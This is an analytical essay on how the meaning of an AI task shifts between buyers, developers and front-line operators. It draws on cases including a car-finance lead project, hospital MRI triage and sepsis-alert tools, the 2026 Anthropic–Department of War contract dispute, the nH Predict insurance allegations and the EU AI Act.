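A shared form is sometimes enough for specialist groups to work together, but in other cases they have to learn a good deal about one another's work. Carlile (2004), in *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming*, explains the difference by distinguishing three kinds of boundary between groups. The storm examples in the table are invented.

| What differs | What people need to do | In the storm case |
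|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Transfer: agree on terms and formats, then pass the information across | The agency lists street addresses and the developer needs map coordinates |
| Interpretation | Translate: find out what others mean by the same words and work out a shared meaning | "Damaged" means unsafe to an inspector and visibly broken to an annotator |
| Stakes | Transform: negotiate, with some people changing what they know or how they work | Better labels would require inspectors to spend days filling in forms for the developer |

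Each row adds to the work of the earlier rows, so people negotiating over stakes still need common words and still need to understand what the others mean. People can easily pick a remedy from the wrong row. A glossary will help with addresses and coordinates, and may help a little with "damaged", but it won't give an inspector with a full schedule a reason to do extra paperwork.

A boundary can also change when something new happens. Shattuck's army officers shared a vocabulary that seemed to work until the situation changed, when some of them discovered that they understood a standard term differently. The mathematics of lost intent best fits the first row, where a message either gets through or doesn't. It fits less well in the second row, where the parties can receive every word intact and still disagree, and in the third, where they may understand one another completely.

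Specialists have more than money at stake. They have spent years learning to do the job in a particular way, and a new shared method can make part of that knowledge worthless. This gives them a reason to resist the method even if they want the project to succeed.

Bechky (2003), in *Sharing Meaning Across Occupational Communities*, studied misunderstandings on a production floor among engineers, technicians and assemblers responsible for the same product. She traced these misunderstandings to differences in the groups' language, where they worked, and how they conceived of the product. People overcame them when someone offered a solution that brought out the differences between their work settings and gave both sides some common ground.

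For example, an assembler may not understand an engineer who explains a drawing by pointing to other parts of it. If the engineer brings the part to the bench and shows where it goes, the assembler can compare the explanation with something familiar, and may also notice that a hand can't reach the bolt. In Bechky's account, people came away with a richer understanding of the product, so the exchange did more than repair a damaged message. This is possible because the person receiving the task has knowledge of their own, whereas the developer in the previous section's information-theory example knew only what the contract conveyed.

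In the storm case, the agency might send the annotators to five flooded houses with an inspector. They would see a waterline halfway up a kitchen wall in a house with an undamaged roof. They could learn from the labelling guide that such houses exist, but a visit would also show them what an inspector checks and which signs might be visible from outside.

### How a good lead became a number

Passi and Barocas's study of a car-finance project is the most detailed record of specialists remaking a task. One of the two researchers spent six months in 2017 working as a data scientist for the parent company, a large American e-commerce and media business, while a subsidiary was trying to improve the leads it sold to car dealers. The case shows how much a task's meaning can change when the people who want a system and the people building it can talk whenever they like. It offers no evidence of how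 procurement, contracts or acceptance tests affect a task, because everyone worked within one corporate group and the project had none of these.

The subsidiary wanted dealers to keep buying its leads, and its project manager thought better leads would achieve this. For some people on the business side, "better" depended on the potential customer's salary, and for others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They could all agree that a good lead was one that brought the dealer business, and in this market that meant somebody who could get a loan.

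However, dealers had different rules for approving loans, so one might accept a person another would refuse. The teams therefore defined a good lead as one that a particular dealer would finance, and the task became matching people to dealers. This was arguably closer to what the dealers wanted than the original phrase.

The company processed almost two million leads in 2017 but had few records of dealers' decisions, because most dealers had little reason to report them. The data scientists advised the business team to start collecting those decisions. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

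Credit scores were an obvious candidate. A business analyst described how two people could have the same age, income and housing costs but very different credit scores, and a dealer would finance one and reject the other. Adding score ranges had already improved the company's predictions of who would get a loan. But US law barred the company from obtaining exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, which people had no reason to give to a firm that didn't lend. The company had only score ranges, and only for about 100,000 leads. The teams hoped that machine learning could predict the ranges for everyone else.

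The ranges came from several suppliers, who divided the scale at different points. One might use 476–525 where another used 451–500, so a person who scored 490 could be in either range. A data scientist was trying to reconcile them when the business analysts suggested the shortcut of sorting people only by whether they were above or below 500, the line the trade associated with approval. He then no longer had to reconcile 376–425 with 401–450, because both were below the line.

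This left the range from 476 to 525, which crosses the line at 500. Of its 50 whole-number scores, 25 are above 500, so if people are spread evenly across them, a person in this range is equally likely to be on either side of the line. The supplier had discarded the information that the new task required, and a great many records were affected. The company also most needed to know about these people, since someone well above or well below 500 is an easier case.

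The data scientist tried several ways to separate them, but his models did little better than chance. He blamed the awkward range and the shortage of other information about each person. Free tax statistics by postal area didn't help. Commercial credit data might have, but he couldn't test it without buying it, and the company chose not to buy it. Two months later, the company halted the project.

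Looking back, the business analyst thought that his side had expected "magic" from data science. He argued that the problem was so hard because people with bad credit have less in common than people with good credit, who pay their bills and have steady incomes. Bad credit can follow from gambling, divorce, unstable work or many other things that don't appear in the records. A model could probably tell a credit score of 750 from one of 450, but the people whose details the company sold were all towards the bottom of the scale.

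This convincingly explains why low credit scores are hard to sort, but not why it should be hard to find people whom dealers will finance, let alone how to keep the dealers as customers. If the dealers had shared their decisions, the company might have built a useful matching model without predicting anyone's credit score. By the end, though, the analyst was describing the last version of the problem as if it were the only one.

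He was also on the business side, where the original intent should have been safest. The business analysts proposed the line at 500. The people who started with the goal helped to replace it, one sensible step at a time, so the change is hard to describe as a loss in transmission.

The replacement would have affected the people who wanted loans. Under the matching version, someone whom most dealers would refuse could still reach the one dealer likely to accept them. Under the credit-score version, a person below 500 might never reach any dealer, including dealers who had financed such people before. Even a perfect credit-score model would have marked the same leads as good for every dealer, although the teams had agreed that dealers differed. But a matching model learns from dealers' past choices and would repeat their prejudices, while a fixed threshold might send people to dealers who had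 previously overlooked them. Passi and Barocas didn't see the teams debate any of this, because the teams were trying to find a problem they could solve with the data they had.

### What "urgent" meant in a Danish hospital

*Before Deployment* (Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen, 2026) examines work between a hospital and an outside developer, who more closely resemble the parties in an AI purchase. It follows the early development of Apollo, a commercial system that analyses brain MRI scans and flags those that may need attention first. The study covers 2019 to 2024 and draws on about 60 hours of observation, six interviews and more than 30 documents. Its first author also managed projects for the developer for part of that time, which gave her unusual access and a possible reason to see the collaboration favourably. Apollo had not reached routine use, so the study can't show whether it helped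 patients.

"Urgent" had several meanings before the system arrived. A neurologist might phone to demand an immediate scan for a stroke patient while a trauma patient was waiting for the same machine. Radiographers, who operate the scanners, reconciled the doctors' demands with what the department could do. One explained that "everyone says their patient is urgent, but the timing depends on the scanner". The timing also depended on who was free to move the patient.

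Apollo added another version, a red mark on a list. During trials in early 2022, a neuroradiologist found the colour stressful and noticed that the system sometimes kept flagging scans that somebody had already reviewed. They thought the ranking could help on a busy shift, but not on a day with only one or two brain scans waiting. The flag's value therefore depended on the length of the queue, which a test of diagnostic accuracy would not measure.

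The parties worked together through workflow maps, pilot plans and slides, which they used to discuss how clinicians worked, where the developers' software would connect and who would be responsible for it. They never agreed on a single definition of Apollo. In different meetings they treated it as a way to save time, a legal risk or a possible source of extra administration, yet the collaboration continued for years. This is much like the museum case, except that Grinnell ended up with a working collection, while the hospital was still planning a trial.

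All three of Carlile's boundaries appear in the case. At the first practical session, staff sent the system scans from 11 patients, and after an hour it had analysed none of them. A type of image critical for detecting strokes had not transferred properly when people uploaded the scans by hand. Automatic transfer solved the problem without anyone having to change their mind.

Settling what a flag meant took more work. Radiologists asked why Apollo had flagged a scan as urgent, and at that stage it couldn't show them. One said they would still have to go through the scan themselves. The clinicians came to treat Apollo as "an extra pair of eyes", which could influence the order of their work but didn't make a diagnosis.

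The question of stakes was harder. At a planning workshop in 2023, a radiographer asked who would be responsible if a neurologist acted on a flag that was wrong. A senior neurologist answered that the decision stayed with the doctor. That covers a doctor who follows bad advice, but staff had also worried about being blamed later for ignoring a flag, and a better map of the workflow would not settle that concern.

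Specialists also decide what other groups see. In *We'll have to see how it works*, by Henkin, Remfry and colleagues, data scientists in three British health-research consortia said they left methodological detail out of presentations to clinicians. Part of the remaking can therefore happen before the other group has a chance to object.

### Whether the view predicts anything

The boundary-object account fits the museum's success and the car project's failure equally well, so it may not explain either. In the car project, "lead quality" fits the definition of a boundary object closely. Several teams used the phrase, each could interpret it to suit its own work, and it remained recognisable throughout. Passi and Barocas call the result "stable yet elastic", which is close to Star and Griesemer's "robust" and "plastic".

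A defender could explain any failure by saying that the phrase was too elastic or that the company needed better shared objects, because nobody has a way to measure elasticity before the outcome is known. Star and Griesemer even hold that groups can fit their work together in an indefinite number of coherent ways. This may well be true, but it doesn't help a buyer foresee which one will result.

The choice of cases makes this worse. The museum lasted long enough to leave an archive. Passi and Barocas picked a project in which the work of formulating the problem was especially visible, although they saw similar things in other projects. Rahlmeier and Hopf contacted 161 people but could schedule only 18 interviews, including four pilots, because each data scientist had to bring in a colleague. Thirteen of their 14 interviewees said that the project had established common ground. Rahlmeier and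 Hopf acknowledge that these teams may have been unusually healthy, since people are unlikely to invite colleagues they are on bad terms with. None of these studies can show how often shared objects succeed.

Still, the view can be tested. If specialists remake a task to suit their own work, the direction of the change should be predictable from their trade. In the car project, each step after the shortage of dealer decisions moved the task towards labels that a data scientist could use to train a model. In the Danish hospital, radiographers turned urgency into a question of scanner time and staff. Both cases fit, but the researchers described them afterwards, when it is easy to see a pattern.

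A fairer test would give people from several trades the same written need and the same data, and ask each of them to define the task. Judges who didn't know who wrote each definition would then try to sort the definitions by trade. If the judges failed, or if two data scientists differed as much as a data scientist and a nurse, that would count against the view. If clearer wording of the need made the definitions converge across trades, the loss view would explain the results better. None of the studies here included such a test.

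The museum example also suggests advice that conflicts with some of the military evidence. Grinnell told people how to work and let them have their own reasons for doing it. In the law-enforcement simulation by Winner and colleagues, commanders and subordinates agreed more closely when the commander explained what mattered without specifying the actions. The most likely reason for the difference is that a collector did roughly the same thing with every mouse and the museum could examine the result, whereas the simulated missions changed without warning. This suggests that an AI buyer should standardise methods for routine work such as labelling photographs, and explain its purposes to anyone who will handle cases that the instructions don't cover. This is a guess from two very different settings, but a buyer could test it on a small scale.

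Taken literally, the claim that a task has no fixed meaning would make it impossible to say that the storm model failed, since "roof damage" would be one legitimate version of the task among several. Passi and Barocas avoid this problem by accepting that every translation is partial and focusing on how each one affects people. The storm model left 46 unfit homes off the list, and the families in those homes are in danger whatever the agency originally intended.

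Someone then has to decide whose danger, time or money counts most, and the museum is a poor guide to that decision. Alexander controlled the budget, and Grinnell controlled the collection. Star and Griesemer admit that their account of these two is much fuller than their account of the collectors and trappers, partly because the university kept the administrators' papers in one place. They also list coercion and silencing among the other ways people settle on a shared version of something. A trapper who disliked the rules about skulls could sell his skins elsewhere, but a nurse who dislikes the definition of "urgent" in the hospital's new software usually has to use it.

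## The view that the parties want different things

A nurse who has to use someone else's definition of "urgent" may understand it and still think it is wrong. People who hold the third view of meaning drift argue that this is common, and that many apparent misunderstandings were disagreements that nobody settled.

Suppose the developer in the storm example knows that the agency wants to find homes unfit to live in. The contract pays $500,000 if the model finds 90% of "storm-damaged homes". Labels drawn on aerial photographs cost $20,000, and the developer is confident of reaching 90% with them. Inspectors' verdicts cost $200,000. Because a flooded kitchen doesn't show from the air, the developer expects a model tested against those verdicts to find only about 60% of the unfit homes and earn nothing. Before other costs, the developer would make $480,000 with the photographs and lose $200,000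 with the verdicts. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991): if a buyer rewards the parts of a job it can measure, effort moves away from the rest.

Calling the buyer does not help here, because this developer already knows what the agency meant. A written record of every decision might expose the choice, but the developer would still lose money by making a better choice.

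### Wording that everyone can sign

Buyers can gain from vagueness too. The agency's housing office may want every unfit home listed, while its finance office may prefer a short list because each unfit home means another family the agency must shelter. Both offices can approve a contract for finding "damaged homes" because the term is vague.

The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg called this strategic ambiguity in *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984). He argued that people in organisations have goals besides the clarity that most communication advice recommends, such as holding a coalition together, and that clear wording can defeat those goals. People with different aims can agree on an abstract phrase, attach their own meanings to it and start work. He called the result "unified diversity". Vague wording also lets a speaker change course later, or deny having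 meant what a listener understood.

The bargain may well be worth making. If the two offices had insisted on settling their dispute first, the agency might have had no damage map when the storm arrived. But someone eventually has to choose the labels. The developer usually does this, and so settles the dispute, perhaps without knowing it existed.

A strategically vague phrase looks much like a boundary object, but proposing a precise version is one way to tell them apart. If everyone still signs a contract that specifies "homes with visible roof damage", their aims were compatible. If the housing office refuses, the deal depended on the vagueness.

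### Speaking for the operators

Star and Griesemer adapted the idea of "translation" for their museum study from Michel Callon and other sociologists. Callon's *Some Elements of a Sociology of Translation* (1986) follows three researchers who wanted to restock the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. In Japan they had seen scallop larvae anchor themselves to collectors that sheltered them from predators, and they wanted to know whether the Breton species would do the same.

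The researchers told the fishermen that their future income depended on the answer, and told fellow scientists that it would fill a gap in knowledge. If the others accepted this, they could reach their own goals only through the researchers' project, which Callon called an obligatory passage point. Some larvae anchored and the fishermen's representatives agreed to the plan, so the researchers could speak for both the scallops and the fishermen. In later trials the larvae stopped anchoring. One Christmas, fishermen dredged up the scallops that the researchers were trying to protect, which showed that a few representatives had agreed on behalf of many fishermen who had not.

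In Callon's sense, translation is a way of gaining the authority to say what other people want. Vendors try to speak for buyers in a similar way when they offer AI before an agency has asked for any. A developer might also tell a hospital that its nurses need a ranked list of patients, and a head of department might confirm it. If the nurses later ignore the list, managers may conclude that the nurses need more training, when nobody had obtained their agreement. A buyer can check whether operators agreed by asking which of them the developer consulted, who picked them, and whether they could have said no.

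### Somebody else's job

Disagreements are easier to leave unsettled when many firms contribute to a system. Engineers divide software into modules so that a person working on one part doesn't need to understand the rest. Large programs would be nearly impossible to build otherwise, but firms can divide responsibility the same way.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Guidelines on responsible AI include questions for engineers about how their systems might cause harm. Those interviewed often felt these questions were outside their power, ability or job, and assumed the previous or next person in the supply chain should handle them.

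In the storm case, an annotation firm marks roofs according to its instructions, the developer trains a model on the labels it bought, a mapping company displays the model's scores as dots on a map, and the agency sends inspectors to those locations. All four do their work, but none is responsible for asking whether a damaged roof means the home is unfit to live in.

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh examined the legal side in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). They describe an "accountability horizon", beyond which a firm can't see who else is involved or what they do. The developer may not know that the agency uses the map to allocate shelter, and the agency may not know where the labels came from. Contracts also let a powerful firm shift responsibility to its customers while keeping control of the technology, and the usage policies of general-purpose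 models can do the same.

This doesn't show that the firms are in conflict. A developer that cannot see how customers use its product lacks information, as in the account of lost intent. However, a firm may prefer not to know, because finding out costs money and may bring liability. If an agency offered to send the developer its inspectors' results for free and the developer declined, lack of information would be a poor explanation.

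### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A 2026 dispute between a buyer and a developer over a system's uses is unusually well documented. Anthropic makes the language model Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Its policy for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Department used the model.

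In autumn 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to accept a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, pointed out that this order contradicted Anthropic's existing contract. The table draws on the California order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file on *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

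| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatens to label it a supply-chain risk, or else to compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the risk label |
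| 4 March | Anthropic receives the formal notice. A Department negotiator emails Amodei that "we are very close here" |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the measures before it |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend a separate designation under another law |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
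| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Department by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

The two sides were closer on the uses themselves than the dispute suggests. ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* quotes a Pentagon spokesman who denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance* reports that the Pentagon also argued that existing laws and military policies covered Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic replied that lawmakers had not written those laws with AI surveillance in mind, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

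They disagreed mainly about who should decide. In Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, a government lawyer describes Anthropic's position as a demand for "an operational veto" over lawful uses. Thayer (2026) defends the Department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that an armed force faces operational uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. A company that thinks its product is unsafe for some purpose has a reason to want that control.

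The two sides exchanged emails and draft wording for three months, so confusion can't explain much of their dispute. The limits were in place before it began, but the Department's policy had changed.

There was still some confusion. In a memo justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later said he was referring to a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said that the Department would have to call them in real time to authorise an exception. The California court described this as an offer to allow exceptions to the usage policy. The company could see the proposal as flexible, while an officer who might have to phone Anthropic during an operation could see it as interference.

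OpenAI, a rival developer, reached its own agreement with the Department on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes some of the wording, which allows the Department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Department got the phrase it wanted, and OpenAI could list the direction of autonomous weapons among its prohibited uses. But the limit depends on what law and policy require, so a reader could conclude that it would disappear if they stopped requiring human control.

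OpenAI rejects that reading and says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. It also relies on technical limits, running the model in the cloud with its own safeguards and not installing it on weapons. After critics attacked the wording as vague (The Intercept, 2026), the parties added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance, including through personal data bought from companies. This fits Eisenberg's account, in which vague wording makes an agreement possible but is hard to keep vague later. But he was describing deliberate ambiguity, and the published text doesn't show what either side intended.

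The courts considered designations under two different laws. The California court found that the Department had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. It also found no reasonable basis for treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur, but said the Department could choose another supplier.

*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit majority's finding that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent uses the Department considered authorised. The two courts' accounts of the technology conflict less than their conclusions do. The California court found that Anthropic could not alter a model after delivering it. The Department's remaining fear was that Anthropic might alter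 a model before delivery. But the California court noted that the Department tests each model before use and had not explained why those tests would miss such a change.

The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Department continue removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal against the August ruling in California. The request for a rehearing in Washington was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it.

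### An estimate allegedly treated as a limit

In the Anthropic dispute, both sides stated their disagreement openly. In the nH Predict case, an insurer allegedly kept the tool's official purpose but quietly used it for another.

NaviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. The tool compared each patient with records of about six million others. A family could use the estimate to plan the patient's return home, but an insurer pays for each additional day of care, so it has a reason to treat the estimate as the number of days to cover.

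These two readings have very different effects. Suppose the estimate is 20 days, the median for similar patients. About half of them need longer. Even if the estimate is accurate, a 20-day limit would end payment too early for that half.

The evidence that staff treated nH Predict's estimates as a limit comes mainly from journalists and plaintiffs. In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023), Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the tool's estimates, and later within 1%. For a patient with a 20-day estimate, 1% is less than five hours. UnitedHealth denied using the tool to decide coverage and described it as a guide to the care a patient might need.

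The families of patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They alleged that the company had substituted the tool's output for doctors' judgement, and that the tool had an error rate of about 90%. That figure is the share of appealed denials that patients succeeded in overturning. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, 100,000 denials lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 succeed. Nobody has reviewed the other 99,800 denials, so the number of wrong denials could in principle be anywhere from 180 to 99,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for denials as a whole.

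In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, partly because UnitedHealth had told patients in its policy documents that clinical staff or physicians would make coverage decisions. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that UnitedHealth had misused the tool. The surviving claims then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence.

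*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. These figures are consistent with the allegations, but they don't show how much of the increase nH Predict caused. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that software may help predict a patient's length of stay, but that they can't end coverage based on the prediction alone.

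### Making responsibility follow the purpose

If parties change a system's purpose to suit themselves, the law can hold them responsible for the new purpose, as the EU's AI Act attempts to do. Under the Act, the provider specifies a system's intended purpose, along with the context and conditions of use. The intended purpose helps determine whether the system counts as high-risk, and therefore what the provider must test and document.

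This gives a provider some reason to describe the purpose narrowly. But sales materials also help define the purpose, so a company can't advertise a damage map for allocating emergency shelter and then escape responsibility by writing "for roof repairs only" in the manual. Providers of high-risk systems also have to consider misuse they could reasonably foresee.

Under Article 25, another party takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market. The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, but it must still supply information and help unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

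A European agency might buy a roof-damage map to plan repairs and later use it to decide which families qualify for publicly funded shelter. The Act lists systems for judging eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, so the agency would probably become the provider. It would then have to manage the risks, produce technical documentation and assess whether the system met the Act's requirements. It might only then discover that nobody had tested the map against home inspections.

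The rule is harder to enforce when a purpose changes only in practice. If managers set an informal target based on a planning estimate, the manual and the contract would still accurately describe what the developer sold. A regulator would need emails, performance targets or testimony from staff to show that the purpose had changed. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European version of the Anthropic dispute could fall outside it.

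These duties are not yet in force. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as eligibility for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses had been due to apply.

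### Telling conflict from confusion

The main objection to this view is that honest people also change a task's meaning. The business analysts in the car-finance project helped to replace their own side's goal. The company commanders in Shattuck's study often missed their battalion commander's intent, though they had no obvious reason to want a different outcome.

Motives are also too easy to find afterwards, because most changes benefit somebody. The storm developer earns the same profit from roof labels whether it misunderstood the agency or ignored it. To tell which happened, a researcher needs evidence that would differ between the two cases.

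One way to tell a misunderstanding from a disagreement is to explain the meaning without changing the incentives. If the developer learns that "damaged" means "unfit to live in" and offers to change the labels, it had probably misunderstood. If it objects that the contract pays for roofs, the parties disagree. Another way is to change the incentives without explaining anything further. The reported change in naviHealth's target from 3% to 1% could serve as such a test, since staff presumably understood the tool equally well before and after. If stays moved closer to the estimates when the target tightened, for patients with similar needs, that would suggest pressure from managers. If they didn't, and training on what an estimate means later changed decisions, confusion would be more likely.

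Researchers could also look at who benefits across many handoffs. Suppose that in 20 purchases, neutral judges find that 16 changes of meaning favoured the party that made them. If changes were equally likely to help or hurt that party, 16 or more would favour it about 0.6% of the time. But specialists tend to turn tasks into forms they know how to handle, which are often cheaper for them too. The count could therefore rule out random error without showing that anyone acted on a conflict of interest.

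Records from the time are more useful for that, especially if they show what a party knew before it chose. An email in which the developer says that roof labels will miss flooded homes, followed by an invoice for roof labels, would be strong evidence that it understood the need. Such records usually stay private unless a dispute reaches court, so the best-documented cases are likely to be ones where conflict was already severe. They are therefore a poor guide to how often conflict, rather than confusion, explains ordinary purchases.

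## The view that operators should adapt the task

The storm agency tells its inspectors to visit as many red dots as they can. Two inspectors turn into a street where the water has reached the windowsills but the roofs are sound, so the map shows no dots there. If they follow this instruction, they will drive past the flooded houses.

Suppose 40 homes with sound roofs stand on flooded streets like this one, and 30 of them are unfit to live in. The inspectors would find about 30 unfit homes in 60 visits to red dots. If they make 20 of those visits to homes on the flooded streets instead, they can expect to find 15 unfit homes there and 20 among the dots, or 35 in all. The agency counts visits to red dots, so it would record the inspectors as having done only two-thirds of their job.

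The fourth view is that the inspectors are right to turn into the street. Operators see each case after the buyer and the developer have made their decisions, and they often know something that neither could have known. A buyer who prevents them from changing the task will sometimes get a worse result.

### Discretion on the front line

The political scientist Michael Lipsky made the best-known case for taking such decisions seriously in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public, and argued that their daily choices and shortcuts add up to the policy people actually receive, whatever the legislature wrote. For example, a law may promise housing aid to families in need, but a caseworker with twenty minutes to review a case decides whether a particular family qualifies.

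Lipsky thought governments could not remove this discretion. The goals they set are often vague or in conflict, cases vary more than the people writing the rules can foresee, and supervisors can't watch most of the work. Unions have long known that employees can bring a workplace close to a halt by following every rule exactly. Some company commanders in Shattuck's experiment failed in a similar way, by carrying on with a mission that events had made pointless.

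However, Lipsky also observed that front-line workers usually have more clients than they can serve, so they ration their time, fall back on routines, and sometimes favour the people who are easiest to help. An inspector who is free to turn into a flooded street could use that freedom to visit only the dots nearest the office.

*Federal Programs Supporting Educational Change*, a RAND study from the 1970s, helps to distinguish these two kinds of freedom. Paul Berman and Milbrey McLaughlin surveyed 293 federally funded American school projects and found that projects tended to work where the plan and the school adapted to each other. For example, teachers rewrote materials to suit their pupils and also changed how they taught. In other schools, staff trimmed the project to fit what they already did and changed nothing about their own work, which Berman and McLaughlin called co-optation.

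They relied heavily on what teachers and project staff reported, and people who have reshaped a project may well rate it more highly. But a buyer can still use the idea of mutual adaptation as a check. If only the system or only the staff have changed since the system arrived, something has probably gone wrong.

### A nurse between the score and the doctor

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can cause organ failure and death. Doctors have no single agreed way to diagnose it, although American hospitals must report how often they complete a standard series of treatment steps. In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched Sepsis Watch, a system to help its emergency department recognise the condition early and finish those steps. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how the hospital's own innovation team developed it.

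An earlier warning system at the hospital had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. This time the team put a nurse between the model and the doctors. The model estimates each patient's risk every hour, and patients who score above 60% appear as red cards on a tablet. A nurse from the rapid response team, which cares for patients throughout the hospital, watches the tablet and phones the emergency doctor about each of these patients, and the doctor decides whether to treat them.

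At that threshold the model's precision was 20%, so four out of five red cards were false alarms. The nurse had to ring a senior doctor, often a stranger, about a patient the nurse had never seen, who probably didn't have sepsis. If the doctor asked why the score was high, the nurse couldn't answer, because the score came with no explanation.

Nurses worked out for themselves how to make this call. They began to read the notes and test results in the patient's medical record before calling, which the design team had not planned. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors, and heard about other habits. Nurses saved up patients from one part of the department for a single call and avoided ringing just before a shift change. Some asked whether the doctor had a moment. One made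 a point of mentioning something from the record to show that this wasn't "a cold call".

This left the scores unchanged, but the doctor heard a short clinical case, which they could argue with, instead of a number. Sandhu and colleagues included the review of the record as an ordinary step when they set out the official workflow in 2020.

### Why the design left this work out

The omission followed from a sensible choice of model. Treatment for sepsis is largely the same whatever caused it, so the team preferred an accurate model to an interpretable one. But a doctor about to start or withhold treatment has to be able to justify that decision, so somebody has to connect the score to a reason. Sendak and colleagues acknowledge that this took a great deal of labour they had not planned for.

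The team also involved the operators by having two nurses help design the system and review several versions of the screen. The team probably found it easier to ask nurses about a screen than about a phone call that none of them had made yet.

Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, call the nurses' work repair. In their account, Sepsis Watch disrupted some of the hospital's social arrangements, including the understanding of who may question whom, and the nurses restored them by managing doctors' moods as well as their information. They argue that organisations undervalue such work because most of the credit for innovation goes to the people who build things. Such work can also go unrecorded. Boag, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *The algorithm journey map*, set out to list every social and technical activity behind Sepsis Watch. They based the list on 20 interviews with the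 engineers and scientists who led the project, so it could easily omit a nurse's habit of not ringing before a shift change.

Some of the nurses' habits worked against the system's purpose, which was to give early warning of sepsis. Several felt uneasy about calling when the record was nearly empty, so they waited for more test results. Patients who developed sepsis at Duke did so about two hours after admission on average, so an hour spent making the call more convincing could use up half of that time. Reading the record could therefore serve as a repair, but it caused delay if the nurse spent too long on it.

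The doctors were less enthusiastic than the nurses. One said that ordering blood cultures, a test for infection, almost guaranteed a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The model's inputs include doctors' own actions, so a warning could reflect what the doctor already suspected. After the interviews, the team stopped requiring nurses to call about patients whose doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment. It also gave nurses more room for written comments. Berman and McLaughlin would have called this mutual adaptation, since the nurses had already adjusted their work to the system when the developers revised it to fit that work.

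Conditions at Duke were unusually favourable. The health system paid for the tool and employed both the people who built it and the nurses who used it, so complaints could be handled within one organisation. Four of the 15 people Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped develop Sepsis Watch. Neither study can separate the value of the score from the value of having an experienced nurse read emergency patients' records, which might have helped even if the nurse had chosen the patients another way.

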